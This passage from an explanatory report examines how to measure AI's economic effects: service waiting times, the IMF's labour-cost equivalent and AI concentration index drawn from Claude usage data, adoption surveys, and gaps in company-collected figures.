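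Democratic lawmakers, policy experts and consumer groups have questioned the commissioner's claims of improvement, according to *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (The Daily Upside, 2026). *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony* (Wagner, 2026) reports that he avoided questions about customer service at a congressional hearing in June 2026. Independent phone checks on a random sample of callers, like those suggested for England's waiting list, would settle much of the dispute.

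The average time can fall even when AI makes a service much worse for some people. Suppose 100 people call an office, and staff solve each problem after a 20-minute wait. The office then replaces most of its staff with a chatbot, which solves 90 of the problems in 5 minutes each. The other 10 callers spend 10 minutes with the chatbot and then wait 45 minutes for the remaining staff. The average time falls from 20 minutes to 10, but the slowest tenth of callers now spend 55 minutes instead of 20. These callers are likely to include people with unusual problems and people who struggle to explain themselves to a machine.

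If enough people dislike the chatbot, the rich may start paying for access to a human. Corvalan's model suggests that if the number of skilled staff stayed the same, those who paid would reach a person quickly, while everyone else who needed one would wait longer than before. The average might not show this, so the figures should be broken down by income.

### Time to a resolved need for the slowest tenth

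A stricter measure would rank everyone who needed a service by the total hours they spent getting it, and report the time within which nine in ten had succeeded. People who gave up would rank last, so they would count against the result, whereas a patient who gives up makes a hospital waiting list shorter. If 88 out of 100 people needed 3 hours or less, 4 needed 12 hours and 8 gave up, the figure would be 12 hours. If 11 had given up, the government would have no figure to report and would have to say that at least a tenth of people never got the service.

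A correct and final refusal should count as "resolved", because some people apply for benefits they aren't entitled to. Independent reviewers would need to check a sample of refusals. The measure also ignores most users. If AI cut the median time from 3 hours to 10 minutes but did nothing for the slowest tenth, the figure would stay at 12 hours, so the median should appear next to it.

Provider records leave out people who never got through, so a statistical office would have to survey a random sample of the whole population. It would ask whether people had needed any service on a fixed list, then keep contacting those who had until they got the service or gave up. It would also need their incomes.

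The sample would have to be large. If one adult in ten needed a service, a survey of 10,000 adults would find about 1,000 users, of whom about 200 would be in the poorest fifth. The tenth of that group who spent the most time getting the service would be only 20 people. With 200 users, the person at the 90th percentile of the sample could plausibly be anywhere from the 86th to the 94th percentile of the population, and the hours can differ a lot across that range.

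The results would also come late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) published its 2025 findings in June 2026, and a survey that follows people for six months would take longer. A monthly figure for the share of people whose need was met within 30 days would be cruder, but it could show within weeks that people answered by a new chatbot were not getting what they needed.

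## How widely AI itself is used

A government that watched only the labour share, poverty and waiting lists during an AI boom could not tell which changes came from AI. A tariff can also lower the labour share, a recession can raise poverty, and a clerk can shorten a waiting list. Measures of AI use, for which AI companies already collect the data, avoid part of this problem because they track the technology directly.

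The most developed example is an IMF staff paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026). It proposes one measure of how much time AI saves and another of the extent to which those savings go to well-paid occupations.

### The labour-cost equivalent

The labour-cost equivalent is what it would cost to pay people for the hours that AI saves. Fan and Nguyen calculate it from data that Anthropic publishes about its chatbot, Claude.

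1. Anthropic samples about a million conversations from one week. Its software matches each one to a task on a US government list of what people in each occupation do.
2. Claude estimates how long a person would need for the task without AI and with it. For modifying existing software, the estimates are 3.54 hours and 0.30 hours, a saving of 3.24 hours.
3. Fan and Nguyen scale up from Claude to all AI services. They assume that people have 200 million conversations a week with Claude and that Claude has a quarter of the market, which makes 800 million in total.
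4. They multiply the hours saved by the average hourly wage for that kind of work in the user's country, and add up the results over a year.

Modifying software accounts for 4.28 percent of conversations, or 34.2 million a week. At 3.24 hours saved per conversation and a US wage of $50.89 an hour, the saving is $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. At each country's own wages, the saving across all tasks in the February 2026 data is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the combined GDP of the 86 countries with good enough wage data. High-income countries account for 96 percent of this saving.

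The total is very uncertain, since other plausible assumptions about Claude's traffic and market share give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The trend is even less reliable. The total seems to have more than doubled since August 2025, when it was $1.2 trillion, mostly because the estimated number of AI conversations rose from 414 million to 800 million a week. But Fan and Nguyen estimate the earlier number from visits to Claude's website, assuming that Claude's market share stayed the same. If Claude had grown only by taking customers from ChatGPT, their method would still show total AI use growing.

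Much of the saved time is not working time. Anthropic (2026) classifies about 35 percent of Claude conversations on weekdays, and almost half at weekends, as personal. In Fan and Nguyen's data, helping students with coursework supposedly saves 2.52 hours per conversation. Fan and Nguyen value those hours at the pay of education workers, although many of the users are probably students doing homework.

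### The AI concentration index

The second measure resembles a Gini index, but it ranks occupations by pay and looks at hours saved instead of income. With *g*ₛ for an occupation's share of all hours saved, *e*ₛ for its share of employment and *R*ₛ for its position in the wage ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the formula is:

AI concentration index = (2 / μ) × Σ gₛ × (Rₛ − ½) × eₛ, where μ = Σ gₛ × eₛ

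The index is positive if the savings go mainly to well-paid occupations and negative if they go mainly to low-paid ones. Its maximum is close to 1.

Suppose a country has three occupations, each with a third of the workers. Food service is the worst paid and has 10 percent of the hours saved, office administration has 20 percent, and software is the best paid and has 70 percent. Each occupation's position is the midpoint of its third of the ranking, so the positions are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Administration is in the middle, so it adds nothing to the index. With μ equal to 1/3, the index is 6 × (0.70 − 0.10) / 9, or 0.4.

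The index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries. It is 0.49 in the United States, because professionals are 23 percent of workers but account for 84 percent of the hours saved. It is 0.84 in India, 0.98 in Tanzania, and close to 1 in many other developing countries.

The formula counts employment twice, which distorts the index when occupations differ in size. Suppose a low-paid occupation has 80 percent of both the workers and the hours saved, and a high-paid one has the other 20 percent. The index should be 0, but the formula gives −0.14. The usual concentration index gives 0 here, and about 0.44 instead of 0.49 for the United States. The distortion hardly affects the poorest countries, since the two formulas agree when a single occupation has all the hours saved.

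Missing data are a bigger problem for those countries. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds the task label when too few people in a country use Claude for that task. Suppose a small country has 200 conversations about one programming task and 200 more spread evenly over 40 clerical, sales and teaching tasks. If the minimum is ten conversations, the second 200 conversations would lose their labels, and programmers would seem to be the only users. About a quarter of the country-level conversations lost their labels, mostly for this reason. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every labelled conversation belonged to one occupational group, so the index could not change. The values near 1 are therefore probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

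The index also assumes that when AI helps with a task, the benefit goes to the occupation that usually does it. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions. If a cleaner asks Claude to help her dispute a bill, the data may record the task as a lawyer's, and the index would then count the saving as a gain at the top of the wage ranking. She may have gained more than anyone, since she could not have paid a lawyer. In the same survey, 27 percent of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

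### What predicts concentration

Income per head is the clearest predictor of the index, which is about 0.09 lower in countries with twice the income. The index is also lower in countries whose regulations the IMF rates as ready for AI, and higher where incomes are more unequal. Regulation may matter less than it seems to, because the IMF's rating rises closely with income and the two are hard to separate.

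The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It fell faster in countries where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that AI models have learned more from those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents, and so give better answers about local matters. The effect is tiny, though, at about 0.004 every three months, so closing a gap of 0.5 would take around 30 years. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that part of the decline could come from Claude attracting a wider range of customers rather than from AI spreading through the economy.

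### Counting users

Other measures count only how many people use AI, without including the value of time. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 18.8 percent in the second quarter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). It was 28.8 percent in the richer "Global North" and 16.2 percent in the "Global South", and the gap between them had widened again.

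*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that Microsoft estimates AI use in each country by combining the share of users who engage with AI, the share of people with a computer, and the ratio of mobile to computer use. In simplified form, if 25 percent of computer users use AI, 40 percent of people have a computer, and 1.5 times as many people use AI on any device as on a computer, the estimate is 15 percent. If that ratio should be 2.5 instead of 1.5, the true figure is 25 percent. Such an error is most likely in poor countries, where many people have only a phone.

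Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) collects several surveys of AI use. It is part of the AI Economic Indicators, a set of three dashboards that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched in June. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, has surveyed employed people in several countries about AI at work. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1.

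| Measure | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64 who used AI during the quarter | United States 33%, Singapore 64% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | People who say they use generative AI at work or at home | United States 62% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Workers who say they use AI in their jobs more than once a month | United States 43%, Ireland 70%, Japan 18% |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude relative to working-age population | Singapore 4.6, India 0.27, Nigeria 0.2 |

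The first two rows differ by almost a factor of two for the same country at about the same time. Part of the reason may be that Microsoft's measure, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), covers only selected websites and apps and excludes AI features inside other software. Microsoft's figures are still better for comparing countries, because the method is the same everywhere. Surveys are better for comparing rich and poor people within a country, because they can include questions about income, while AI companies usually know roughly where their users are but not what they earn.

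### Who keeps the saved time

An accountant who earns $50 an hour needs four hours to do a tax return, or one hour with AI, so the labour-cost equivalent for the three hours saved is $150. If she works for herself and charges the same as before, she keeps the $150. If competitors force her price down, her customers get it. If she is on a salary and her employer gives her four times as many returns, the employer gets it, and three of her colleagues may lose their jobs. The measure is $150 in every case. Fan and Nguyen say they cannot tell from their data whether workers or firms gain.

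The little direct evidence available suggests that workers did not gain much at first. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to employment records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but AI had no measurable effect on their pay or hours. AI has improved a lot since then, so the time savings are probably larger now, though pay has not necessarily risen.

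A rough comparison for the United States supports the same conclusion. If the time saved there were worth 4.2 percent of GDP, the average for high-income countries, it would come to about $1.3 trillion a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in benefits from AI beyond what they pay for it. The two figures measure different things, but a gap this large suggests that most of the value goes to someone other than the user, or that the labour-cost equivalent is too high.

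People who use AI heavily can also end up earning less. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour. AI then lets her work three times as fast, but clients start paying a quarter as much per word. She now uses AI all day but earns $30 an hour. Something like this may have happened on the freelance site Upwork, where Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that earnings in the most affected kinds of work fell by about 5 percent after the release of ChatGPT.

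People can also gain from AI without using it. A patient benefits if AI helps a company discover her medicine, and a retired shareholder benefits if AI raises profits. A cash dividend financed by taxes on AI profits would reach people who have never used a chatbot. In the five-household example, only taxes and transfers differ between paying the dividend and letting owners keep the gains, so every measure of AI use would be the same in both cases. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls widespread adoption "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a broader economic impact.

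### Separating AI from everything else

Measures of use show where AI is used, but not how incomes would have changed without it. Comparing users' incomes with other people's doesn't help much, because users tend to be better off to begin with. Comparing incomes before and after AI arrived mixes its effects with those of interest rates, tariffs and everything else that changed.

Economists often compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. A Stanford dashboard does this monthly with payroll records. It builds on a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who first reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same firms, which removes shocks that hit a whole firm but may not account for technology companies cutting back on junior programmers after a hiring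 boom in the pandemic.

Even a clean comparison shows only a difference between groups, as in the research on the labour share that Grossman and Oberfield reviewed. Suppose pay would have grown by 4 percent in all occupations without AI. With AI, it grows by 1 percent in exposed occupations and by 3 percent in the others, where displaced office workers hold down pay by competing for jobs. AI has then reduced pay growth by 3 percentage points in the first group and 1 point in the second, but the comparison shows only the 2-point difference between them.

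A change in the Gini index is even harder to attribute to AI, because the index also depends on profits, prices, taxes and who owns shares. An IMF model in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) shows how adopting AI could widen inequality by helping skilled workers most and moving income from young workers to older people who own assets. A country could therefore improve its score for AI use while its incomes became less equal.

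Governments can get better evidence about their own services. If a benefits agency introduces an AI assistant in half of its offices, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later, it can compare how long applicants in the two groups wait for a correct decision. This would show how the assistant affects those applicants, though not how AI affects the whole income distribution.

### Companies that count their own customers

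Microsoft and Anthropic sell AI, so both benefit if it appears to spread quickly and widely. Neither appears to have falsified its figures, and Anthropic publishes data that outsiders can use to criticise its conclusions. But a company can increase its user count without changing many people's lives.

The definition of a user is the easiest to change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that almost 90 percent of American generative AI users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. The share of people using AI in the same country can therefore be 62 percent if all users count, about 55 percent if only weekly users count, or about 15 percent if only daily users count.

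Bundling has a similar effect. If a phone maker adds an AI summary to every web search, everyone who searches would count as an AI user, whether or not they read the summary. Microsoft currently prevents this by excluding built-in features, but that also leaves out people who benefit from them.

Free accounts give people something useful, but they make the number of users an imperfect measure of how fairly the gains are shared. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan, and Google made a similar offer to customers of the phone company Jio. The number of users can rise quickly after such an offer and fall when it ends. A free user also counts the same as someone with the best model. A ChatGPT Pro subscription, presumably for a full year, would cost 38.6 months of income in low-income countries, according to a calculation in aleximas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?*.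 Practice also matters. PPC Land reports an Anthropic finding that people who have used Claude for at least six months succeed more often than newer users, even at the same kind of task.

Even well-justified changes in method can make a data series hard to compare over time. In June 2026 Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and added sessions in which Claude works on long tasks by itself. This was sensible because people had started using Claude differently, but anyone who updates the concentration index will have to work out how much of any change comes from the new method. A statistical office should set its own fixed definition, such as use on at least four days in the past month, and collect the figures itself.

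### Countries and groups left out

Low use is more informative than high use. If hardly anyone in a region uses AI, people there are getting few of its direct benefits, and usage figures can show this within months. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Use is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos than their income and internet access would suggest, probably because AI works less well in their languages. This suggests that improving AI in those languages could help, which income statistics would not show.

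Groups within a country can be left out too. Women made up only 12 percent of the Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their sessions. The sample excludes infrequent users and doesn't represent the population, so the true share may be quite different, but the gap is large enough to justify a representative survey. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that computing and teaching account for almost three quarters of AI use in middle-income countries, compared with more than half in rich countries.

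The World Bank left low-income countries out of that analysis because it had too few observations. Microsoft assigns some countries a regional average, which would hide a country that is far behind its neighbours. So the people most likely to miss out on AI are also the most likely to be missing from company data. Existing household surveys would cover many of these people and show results by income if they added two questions, on how often people use AI and what stops them from using it more.
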